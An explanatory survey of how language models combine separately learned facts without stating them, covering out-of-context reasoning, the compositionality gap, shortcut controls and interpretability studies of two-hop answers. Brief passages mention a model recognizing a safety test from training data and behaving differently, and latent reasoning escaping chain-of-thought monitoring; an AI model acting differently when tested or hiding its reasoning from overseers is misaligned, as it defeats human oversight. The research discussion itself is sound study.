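# How language models infer knowledge that no single training document states

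## What it means for a model to know something no document says

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Most of what it can tell a user about the world is stated somewhere in that text, but it can sometimes give a correct answer that no single document contains and that follows from several documents taken together.

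The primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer, Camilo José Cela, follows from two facts. Swift was born in 1989, which any biography of her mentions, and Cela won the 1989 prize, which any list of laureates mentions. Both are stated facts, meaning that at least one training document expresses each of them directly. But either kind of document is unlikely to mention both people. Cela's winning in Swift's birth year is therefore an unstated conclusion, meaning that the documents jointly imply it but, as far as anyone can tell, none of them states it.

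In this field, saying that a model "knows" something describes how it behaves and leaves open whether it has beliefs in any richer sense. *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) uses "internalize" instead and explains the term through behaviour. A model has internalized the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it suggests a trip to Rome when someone asks how to reach the tower from London.

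### How text becomes weights

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token of output. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

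The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and moves on to other text. The finished model has no archive of documents to search. Anything the model retains from the biography of Swift is stored as small changes to weights that the list of laureates also changed, and training never needs to process the two documents together.

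Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers in this area rely on it heavily because it lets them teach a model synthetic (invented) facts that it cannot have learned anywhere else.

### Triples, hops and bridge entities

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) writes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Its running example joins (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) to (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula). In general, the two triples are (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). The shared item, e2, is the bridge entity, and a question that combines the two facts does not name it.

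A relation works like a mathematical function. If e1 is "Superstition" and r1 looks up a song's singer, then r1(e1) = e2, where e2 is Stevie Wonder. Each lookup is a hop. Asking for Stevie Wonder's mother takes one hop, and asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" takes two, written r2(r1(e1)) = e3. The two questions are useful to compare because they have the same answer. The notation only works if each lookup returns a single answer, so Yang and colleagues keep to cases with one correct answer or one that is much better known than the rest.

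For the Nobel question, e1 is Taylor Swift, r1 is "birth year", e2 is 1989, r2 is "literature laureate of" and e3 is Cela. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines a k-hop fact as a chain of k such lookups, each starting from the result of the previous one, with k − 1 bridge entities.

### Where the inference can happen

Inference is easiest to observe when a model writes down its intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. In Evans's example, the model first writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that the 1989 laureate was Cela, and then answers. Once the model has written "1989", that text is part of the input to every later forward pass, so only a one-hop question remains.

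It is a little odd that this helps, since writing a sentence down gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the way training text clusters by topic. Their example is the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris and the page on Paris describes its climate, but a page about a country rarely describes the weather in its capital. Suppose A is what the question gives, C is what it asks for, and B is an intermediate item that carries all of A's bearing on C. Then

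P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Both probabilities on the right concern things that often appear together in the training data, while the one on the left concerns a pair that may never appear together there.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified learner. The variables form a chain in which each depends on the one before, and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. Its training objective favours a uniform guess wherever it has no relevant data, so its direct estimate for two variables that are not neighbours is just the uniform guess. An estimate made through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the true answer and the uniform guess. If the true answer has weight λ, between 0 and 1, the squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on samples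 from artificial networks of 100 variables. Intermediate steps improved the estimates only when each sample covered a local neighbourhood of variables. For pairs that never appeared together, direct estimates tended towards the overall frequency of the target value. In the Nobel question, that would be roughly like naming a frequently mentioned laureate whatever the year.

A model can also answer at once, with no written steps, which is called latent reasoning. Both lookups must then happen in the single forward pass that produces the first token of "Camilo". *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) defines the multi-hop form as recalling separately learned facts and composing them without generating the intermediate result. In its example, the intermediate result is the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the model may not write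 "1984" before it answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that this ability barely emerges even in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The same paper points out that a model taking two latent hops for each step it writes could, in principle, reason twice as deep as a one-hop model with a chain of thought of the same length.

Less intuitively, a model may do much of the inference during training, before anyone asks the question. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned models on documents that gave only distances, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. Afterwards a model could identify City 50337 as Paris, which no document had stated. One way to picture this is as compression. A network could store thousands of distances separately, or it could link the unfamiliar name to a place whose geography it already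 represents and derive the distances from that. Training for accurate prediction can favour the second option.

To support this reading, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and did not let it write out any reasoning. It essentially failed the city task. If the model could not identify the city with the evidence in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so by recalling the same evidence within one forward pass, so the identification probably happened during fine-tuning. The argument is indirect, and they did not try to find prompts that would have helped. Evans is also cautious, and says that only part of the reasoning happens in training, and only for certain inductive cases. A question about what people eat in City 50337 presumably depends on both training and the moment of answering, because the model learns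 the link to Paris in training but still has to look up the food when it answers.

### Deduction and induction

The Nobel answer is a deduction, because it must be true if both facts are true. Identifying City 50337 takes induction, in which a model finds the pattern behind many observations. A single distance from Sydney fits a ring of places on the globe, so no single document identifies the city. The researchers also added noise to the distances, so even the full set only makes Paris overwhelmingly likely. In a purer case of induction, they trained models on individual coin flips and then asked for the coin's bias, which no number of flips can prove.

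A deductive inference fails if any of its steps is missing or false, whereas an inductive conclusion can survive the loss of almost any single document because the others still support it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds a third kind of inference, abduction, in which a model uses facts from its earlier training data to infer a hypothesis that would explain what it observes.

### Counting what follows

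Unstated conclusions outnumber stated facts by a wide margin, and simple counting shows why. Take N entities and suppose that R relations apply to each, every one leading to a single other entity. That gives N × R single facts. A two-hop chain can start at any of the N entities, follow any of R relations, and then follow any of R relations again, so there are N × R² of them. Chains of k hops number N × Rᵏ. With a million entities and 20 relations:

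| Hops | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N × R | 20 million |
| 2 | N × R² | 400 million |
| 3 | N × R³ | 8 billion |

These counts are upper limits. Many relations do not apply to every entity (a year has no mother), and some chains are trivial, such as the spouse of a person's spouse, who is that person. Many chains also share an answer. For example, going from a person to their birth year to that year's literature laureate gives the same result for everyone born in 1989, and all 8 billion three-hop chains end at one of the same million entities. Documents also state some of the conclusions. Even if only one three-hop chain in a hundred were both worth asking about and absent from the text, that would leave 80 million, four times the number of single facts.

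By the same count, storing every chain separately would multiply the storage by 20 for each extra hop, whereas a model that can join facts needs to store only the single ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as an open question whether models go hop by hop or encode the composed relation directly. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls combined facts as separate items, correcting the single facts will never be enough to correct the combined ones.

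### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that published work supports but nobody has drawn. In his first case, he combined medical articles reporting that a fatty acid in fish oil can lower blood viscosity with others reporting abnormally viscous blood in some patients with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers. He proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which no article had suggested.

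In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern, in which one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and neither cites the other. B is the bridge entity. By then they had seven such cases, including one with eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. They attributed the missed connections to specialization, because as fields split, the possible links between them multiply faster than the articles do. In *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, Davies (1989) listed five forms of hidden conclusion, including an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises and the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests. These two correspond closely to deduction and induction.

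But "influences" is a looser relation than "birth year", and Swanson and Smalheiser were explicit that joining A to B and B to C yields a hypothesis worth testing, not proof of a link between A and C. For fish oil, a test came soon. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from about 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reasonably took an early report of the trial as support for his method. The full results were narrower than his hypothesis, which had not distinguished between primary and secondary Raynaud's. Patients with the primary form benefited, but patients with the secondary form did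 not.

Swanson's method puts the two literatures side by side. His software, Arrowsmith, listed the words shared by article titles in both, and a subject expert judged which of those words were meaningful. Language models can be trained without this step, in which case a model that connects the two literatures must do so through its weights or through text it writes itself.

### The term "out-of-context"

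Researchers already used "in-context learning" to mean what a model learns from examples in its prompt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced the contrasting term "out-of-context" in a 2023 workshop abstract, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training examples defined a string ("xyz" stands for Cleopatra), and separate examples contained questions about it with answers. The definitions still affected the model's answers to new questions, although definition and question never appeared in the same text. The models also learned a definition more readily when it carried a marker that had accompanied accurate definitions earlier in training.

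Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term, with credit, and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*. A model reasons out of context when a training document influences its output even though the document and the prompt are related only in a non-obvious way that takes real understanding of both to see. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented statements, for example that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and, in a separate document, that Pangolin answers in German. They then prompted the models to respond as Latent AI's assistant would. The best model reached 9% accuracy on these two-document tests. The researchers worried that a model that had read about a safety test during training might recognize it later and behave accordingly, with nothing in the prompt or the written reasoning to show why.

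Evans's 2026 definition is broader. Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a model reaches a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, which contains the text the model is given and what it has written so far. The definition does not require influence from a particular document, so long arithmetic done without written steps qualifies. The Nobel question qualifies if the model answers immediately. If the model writes "1989" first, it still reaches a conclusion that no document states, but it does so by reasoning in context. Evans acknowledges that other definitions are in use and that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorized the answer. He thinks the Swift example is probably not memorized, but a quiz page that mentions Swift and Cela together would be enough to give a model a shortcut, a way to reach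 the right answer without combining the two facts.

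## How researchers tell inference from recall

Almost any two-hop question about the real world could have a shortcut like the quiz page that mentions both Swift and Cela. Researchers therefore put much of their effort into ruling out such shortcuts as the source of a correct answer.

### Right answers without inference

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, since she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted that year's Games. A model can reach this answer by combining the two facts, but also by several shortcuts.

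Some training document may state the answer. For example, a fan page might say that Johansson was born in the year of the Los Angeles Olympics, in which case the model only has to recall that fact rather than infer it.

The first and last items, e1 and e3, may also have appeared together in training documents for unrelated reasons. Johansson is American, and many documents mention her and the United States without mentioning sport. A model trained on them learns to associate the two, so when a prompt contains her name and calls for a country, the model may answer "the United States" regardless of the rest of the prompt.

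A model may also answer correctly by guessing a common answer. The United States hosted two of the eleven Summer Games from 1960 to 2000. If a test required naming the host country for each person's birth year, and the people were spread evenly across those Olympic years, a model that always answered "the United States" would be right about 18% of the time without using anyone's birth year.

A quick check is to ask about a different person. Adele was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, so the host country for her birth year is South Korea. If a model names the United States or Britain instead, its correct answer for Johansson is more likely to have come from a shortcut.

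The problem is older than large language models. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined reading tests that supplied several paragraphs and asked questions meant to require more than one of them. A version of BERT, an early language model, that used only single paragraphs still scored 67 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. About 35% of the questions built around a bridge entity needed only one hop, because the other paragraphs were not plausible alternatives to the right one. Researchers can at least see all the text supplied in a reading test, but when the facts are in a model's weights, the relevant text is somewhere in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

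### The compositionality gap

A wrong two-hop answer is ambiguous too, since the model may simply not know one of the facts. To separate ignorance from a failure to combine, Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked the single-fact questions as well. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers wrongly among those whose single facts it answers correctly:

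gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both single facts right)

Here are invented results for two models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both single facts right | 400 | 800 |
| Both single facts right, two-hop answer right | 240 | 480 |
| Both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong | 160 | 320 |
| At least one single fact wrong, two-hop answer right | 30 | 10 |

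The smaller model's gap is 160/400, or 40%, and the larger model's is 320/800, also 40%. Overall two-hop accuracy rises from 27% to 49% only because the larger model knows more facts. Dividing the failures by all 1,000 questions instead would give 16% and 32%, which would make the larger model look worse at combining facts.

The last row covers questions where the model apparently lacked a fact it needed, so it probably did not reach any correct answers by combining the two facts. The smaller model got 30 of 600 such questions right and the larger one 10 of 200. Both rates are 5%, which is a crude estimate of how often shortcuts work.

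Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in several sizes on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Their result resembled the invented table. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that single-fact accuracy improved faster with model size than two-hop accuracy did, so the gap did not shrink. The survey takes this to mean that reasoning ability does not depend on a model's size.

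That is too strong as a general rule. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on newer models using four tasks, including giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family. However, it shrank more slowly as the models grew, and it did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Two of the four tasks involved arithmetic or translation, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3.

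Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its model that answers directly.

The gap is a useful measure, but it can be too small or too large. Shortcuts make it too small because it counts every correct two-hop answer as a success. It can also be too large because, as *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out, a model that answers a single-fact question correctly once may not reliably produce that fact within a longer question. That paper breaks each question into its underlying facts and matching sub-questions, and counts a failure to combine only if the model has passed checks on both.

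### Removing the shortcuts from real facts

Sohee Yang, the lead author of the study that used "Superstition" as its running example, and four co-authors created SOCRATES, a test dataset built from real facts and intended to exclude the shortcuts. They presented it in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024; published version 2025).

The researchers chose the relations and facts carefully, then excluded every question whose starting entity (e1) and answer (e3) might have appeared together in training. This guards against two shortcuts, because a document that states the conclusion nearly always mentions both e1 and e3, and a document that links them for some other reason always does. The paper illustrates the problem with the Johansson question, which should fail the filter because she and the United States often appear together.

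The filter has to be conservative because most developers do not publish their training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, think that searching such large amounts of text is too hard to allow strong conclusions about how much models have memorized.

Guessing needs a separate control, since a model can guess "the United States" for someone it has never seen mentioned alongside the country. SOCRATES leaves out cases where a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match between the question and the answer. (Asked for the father of the founder of the Ford Motor Company, a model could get halfway to "William Ford" by copying a word.)

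Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, show how a guess test can work. For a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the correct answer is Yoko Ono, through the bridge entity John Lennon. They gave the model two damaged versions of the prompt:

- "The spouse of the performer is", with the song removed. If the model still names Ono, it may just be naming a famous spouse.
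- "The spouse of Imagine is", with the relation removed. If the model still names Ono, it is probably relying on a direct association between her and the song.

The researchers dropped a question if the model answered it correctly from either version with a piece missing. This removed 10% to 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The share could be much higher among questions the model answered correctly in full, because a model that gets the full question wrong will rarely get it right with a piece missing.

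SOCRATES reports a score called latent composability, which is roughly the reverse of the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing any steps, counting only questions whose single facts the model knows. The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% when it was a year.

Models did much better when they could write the steps out, so the low score on years is unlikely to come from missing facts or a misread question.

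### Why the type of bridge matters

The Nobel question also runs through a year. If a model from that period had answered it immediately and correctly, how likely is it that the model had combined the facts? Suppose a model combines them with probability p, and when it fails to do so, a shortcut gives the right answer with probability s. The share of correct answers that come from combining is then

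p / (p + (1 − p)s)

If shortcuts work 5% of the time and a model successfully combines the facts 80% of the time, as for countries, about 99% of its correct answers come from combining the facts. If it combines them only 5% of the time, as for years, that share falls to about 51%, or to about 21% if shortcuts work 20% of the time. A correct answer is therefore weakest as evidence of inference on the questions that models find hardest.

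The reason years are so much harder is less clear. One plausible explanation is that countries are frequently described by their properties, such as a capital, a currency or a language, whereas a year more often appears as a detail about something else. A model may therefore get less practice at starting from "1989" and finding what goes with it.

Precision may also matter. A model that has only placed Swift's birth in the late 1980s can't reliably name the laureate from her birth year, because neighbouring years have different laureates.

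Some country questions may also barely be two-hop questions. For a famous landmark, the model may retrieve the country as soon as it processes the name, which leaves only one real lookup. The SOCRATES researchers found that models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often on question types with higher composability. That finding fits all three explanations, so it does not help much in choosing between them.

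A newer test of this kind gives results between the two extremes. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains from 30 relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed any chain in which two non-neighbouring items had a direct link in the database. They also confirmed that each model knew every fact in the chains they tested it on. Three large open models, from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, with written reasoning switched off.

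The researchers also put the facts in the prompt, gave every item an invented name, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. All three models then answered every two-hop question correctly. The models could evidently interpret two-hop questions, so their difficulty was in combining facts from memory.

The weak point of *ImplicitHop* is its filter, which uses a missing Wikidata link as a sign that two names seldom appear together. The link is only a rough guide, because two people can appear in many of the same news stories without a Wikidata entry connecting them.

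### Invented facts and arbitrary numbers

Researchers can avoid searching the training data by making the facts up. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No earlier document connects Russ with Showing, so a model that does better than chance on questions about where Russ's spouse was born must have combined the two facts.

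The researchers also looked for partial success that accuracy would miss. For two of the models, they compared the probability of the correct answers with the probability of answers shuffled at random between questions. If a model favored the right city even slightly, the correct answers would be more probable than the shuffled ones, though the model might never produce a correct answer.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) takes a similar approach with small models and a fixed population. The bridge entity is always one of 100,000 individuals, so a model has almost no chance of guessing it. For people in the held-out group, models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but mostly failed when a single question asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

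The weakness of synthetic facts is that a model may store them differently from facts it learned in ordinary training. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, each bridge entity appeared in only two single facts and one two-hop fact. A real country appears in thousands of facts, and a model has presumably had much more training in using it as a starting point.

The other approach uses real facts but connects them in ways that nobody would have a reason to write down. Ryan Greenblatt uses it in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. For example, he asks models which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but probably few documents connect the two facts.

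Greenblatt chose his question templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate numbers. He also tried to avoid steps that are too familiar to count as lookups. The phrase "17th US president", for example, is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that asking for that president's birthday is nearly a one-hop question. To check the facts themselves, he gave the single-hop questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% correctly. It also answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

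But the test uses only a moderate number of templates, and the scores depend on which facts fill them. When Greenblatt switched to facts that he expected to be better known, Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. He has no confident explanation for the fall. It is therefore hard to treat a single percentage from this test as a measure of a model's general ability to combine facts.

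The three kinds of control can also fail in different directions:

| Control | How a shortcut could remain | What ability it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts, with linked pairs removed | The filter misses a document that mentions e1 and e3 together | Combining facts about closely connected topics, which the filter tends to remove |
| Synthetic facts | Hardly at all, if both facts are invented and taught separately | Combining facts learned in ordinary training |
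| Real facts linked by arbitrary numbers | A common answer happens to be right, or a document states the odd connection | Combining facts through people, places or other familiar bridges |

### When the test hides the ability

Stricter controls make it easier to conclude, wrongly, that a model cannot do something. Balesni and colleagues distinguish between "spurious successes", which come from memorization and shortcuts, and "spurious failures", which come from an artificial set-up. Their own study could easily have ended in a spurious failure if it had tested only invented facts. The models failed completely to combine two invented facts taught in separate documents, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real.

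Balesni and colleagues note that it would have been misleading to conclude from the first result alone that language models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning. They add that this conclusion would have reassured anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their chains of thought.

A test can also underestimate a model's ability because of how the prompt is written. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two recalled numbers without written steps, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 64.7% of the time. When he repeated the question five times in the same prompt, accuracy rose to 84.7%, although the repetitions added no information.

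If a model succeeds on a test that actually blocks shortcuts, it can combine facts, at least in that setting. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may still succeed with other facts or another prompt.

Accuracy also gives little information about how a model reached its answer. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama 3 model that had correctly given the birth years of films' directors, they found no readable trace of the directors. The model may have gone straight from film to year, or it may have represented the director in a form their method could not detect.

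## What happens inside a model when it joins two facts

Researchers record a model's internal states while it processes a question to find out how it reaches an answer. For the earlier prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, a model that combines the two facts has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse.

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state, and every layer updates it. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's state separately, and many researchers think that models look up most of their facts there. Information only moves forwards through the text, so the state at "Imagine" can reflect the words "the performer of" before it but not the "is" after it. The model has to produce its answer from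 the state at "is".

If the model goes hop by hop, Lennon should appear in the state at "Imagine", and Ono should appear at "is" some layers later.

### Turning hidden states into words

A tool called the logit lens converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into next-token probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives an example in which the word "cat" emerges several layers before the output.

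The logit lens can miss information that an early state holds in some other form. Patchscopes, a newer tool, uses the model itself to decode hidden states. Researchers run the model on a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". During this run, they replace the hidden state at "x" with the one from "Imagine" in the first run. If the model then writes "John Lennon" and describes him, the state at "Imagine" must have contained Lennon in a form that the model could use.

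Patching means replacing an internal state in one run of a model with a state from another run. Researchers can use it to test cause and effect, because if the answer changes, the model was presumably relying on the state they replaced.

### Measuring each hop separately

Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops one at a time in Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their recall score for a hidden state x is

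recall(x) = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder")

The score means little by itself, so the researchers compared it with the score after swapping "Superstition" for "Thriller". If a model had not identified the singer, its score would be higher with the right song only half the time. At the best layer, the score was higher with the original prompt in 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion weights, 72% for 13 billion and 78% for 70 billion. When the researchers instead changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the score was higher with the original prompt in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases.

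The second hop needed an intervention. If a model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, then pushing its state further towards Stevie Wonder should make its output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The researchers nudged the state by a tiny amount α in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

x + α∇recall(x)

In the next test, the two outputs moved closer together in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Increasing model size helped only with the first hop.

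In the smallest model, the two effects occurred together in up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This is weak evidence that they are parts of a single process, because one effect occurred in up to 71% of prompts and the other in up to 64%, so they would have coincided in about 45% even if they were unrelated. The evidence is better for some types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed both effects in more than 64% of prompts, a threshold the researchers chose because it equals 80% of 80%.

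A nudge can also have the expected effect even when the model gets the question wrong, so the method doesn't measure accuracy. It tests one layer at a time, and Yang and colleagues think their figures may understate what the models can do, since information could take other routes. The flat result for the second hop may also be specific to Llama 2, because the compositionality gap did shrink with size in Llama 3, at least up to 70 billion weights.

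### From "Imagine" to Ono

Biran and colleagues traced the route in more detail with Patchscopes, in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The table gives the average layer at which each stage first showed up in four of them, for questions that the models answered correctly:

| Model | Total layers | Bridge readable at end of description | Information reaches last token | Answer readable at last token |
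|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |

The researchers looked for where information moved by stopping "is" from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. If the answer changed, those layers had been carrying information used to produce it. With this and two other methods, they detected the transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. In much later layers, starting at around layer 28 in Llama 3 8B, updates to the last token's state began to promote the first token of the answer more than any other token.

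The order in the table is consistent with the model resolving the description first and then looking up the second fact. But Patchscopes detected the bridge at the end of the description in only 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions. In the rest, either the tool did not detect it or the model reached the answer another way.

Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts. They could still read the bridge in 41% to 78% of these cases, so a model could evidently find Lennon and then fail to find Ono. In four of the six models, the bridge tended to appear later in the failures than in the successes. Llama 3 8B had the largest relative delay, from layer 8.9 in the successes to layer 11.9 in the failures. In the other two models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

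Researchers have proposed that a model sometimes fails to join two facts because it identifies the bridge, the entity that links them, too late, after the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there. This method, called back-patching, adds no outside information, but it lets the early layers process a state that already contains the bridge. It produced correct answers to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

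Those figures are generous, because the researchers counted a success if any pairing of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairings, and nobody knows in advance which one will work. The result shows that many of the failing models had what they needed to answer, but Biran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't provide a practical fix.

### The order in which facts are stored

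A late bridge is a problem because each layer runs only once per forward pass, in a fixed order. Suppose a model stores "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" in layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" until layer 20. By then, layer 10 has already run, so the model can't use it to retrieve Lennon's spouse in that pass. A direct question about Lennon's spouse avoids this problem because it names Lennon.

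If each fact sits in one randomly chosen layer, the first fact is equally likely to come before or after the second, so the order is right about half the time. (With 32 layers, the figure is 48%, because both facts may land in the same layer.) Balesni and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that if order were the only obstacle, models should get about 50% of two-hop questions right.

Now suppose that the model stores two copies of each fact in four different layers. Write F for a copy of the first fact and S for a copy of the second. From the earliest layer to the latest, the copies can fall in six equally likely orders:

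FFSS, FSFS, FSSF, SFFS, SFSF, SSFF

The model only needs some F with an S after it. Every order except SSFF has one, so a usable order exists in 5 cases out of 6, or 83%. With c copies of each fact, the only failure is the order in which every S comes before every F, and the chance of a usable order is

1 − 1/C(2c, c)

where C(2c, c) is the number of ways to choose c places out of 2c. Three copies of each give 95%. Running the same layers twice, as looped transformers do, would make even a single copy enough.

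This picture is useful, but it doesn't fit the evidence very well, and something else must also be going wrong. Two copies would explain the 80% that the best models reached on SOCRATES when the bridge was a country. But bad ordering alone can't push the rate much below 50%, and these models reached only 5% when the bridge was a year. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order through training, but this did not enable models to combine invented facts.

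### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single two-hop answer. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to one recognizable concept. They traced which features strengthened which others on this prompt and grouped those with similar meanings. The resulting diagram shows two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". In the other, features for Dallas promote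 "Austin" directly. The model used both routes at once, so its answer came from both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

A diagram of a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare the model to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

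In the most direct test, researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This result is hard to explain unless the model derives the capital from its internal representation of the state.

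The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation could outweigh the shortcut. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required stronger activation. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model moves the bridge from one token to another. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes.

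A later study makes the Dallas case look less like a lucky pick. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping of features and tested it on 100 questions about capitals in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The bridge was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Their program found a group of features for the bridge in 97 questions, and a manual check found such features in two more. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. But models handle countries best as bridges, and probably handle states similarly well, so the same search on birth years could easily turn out differently.

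### When the answer shows up before the bridge

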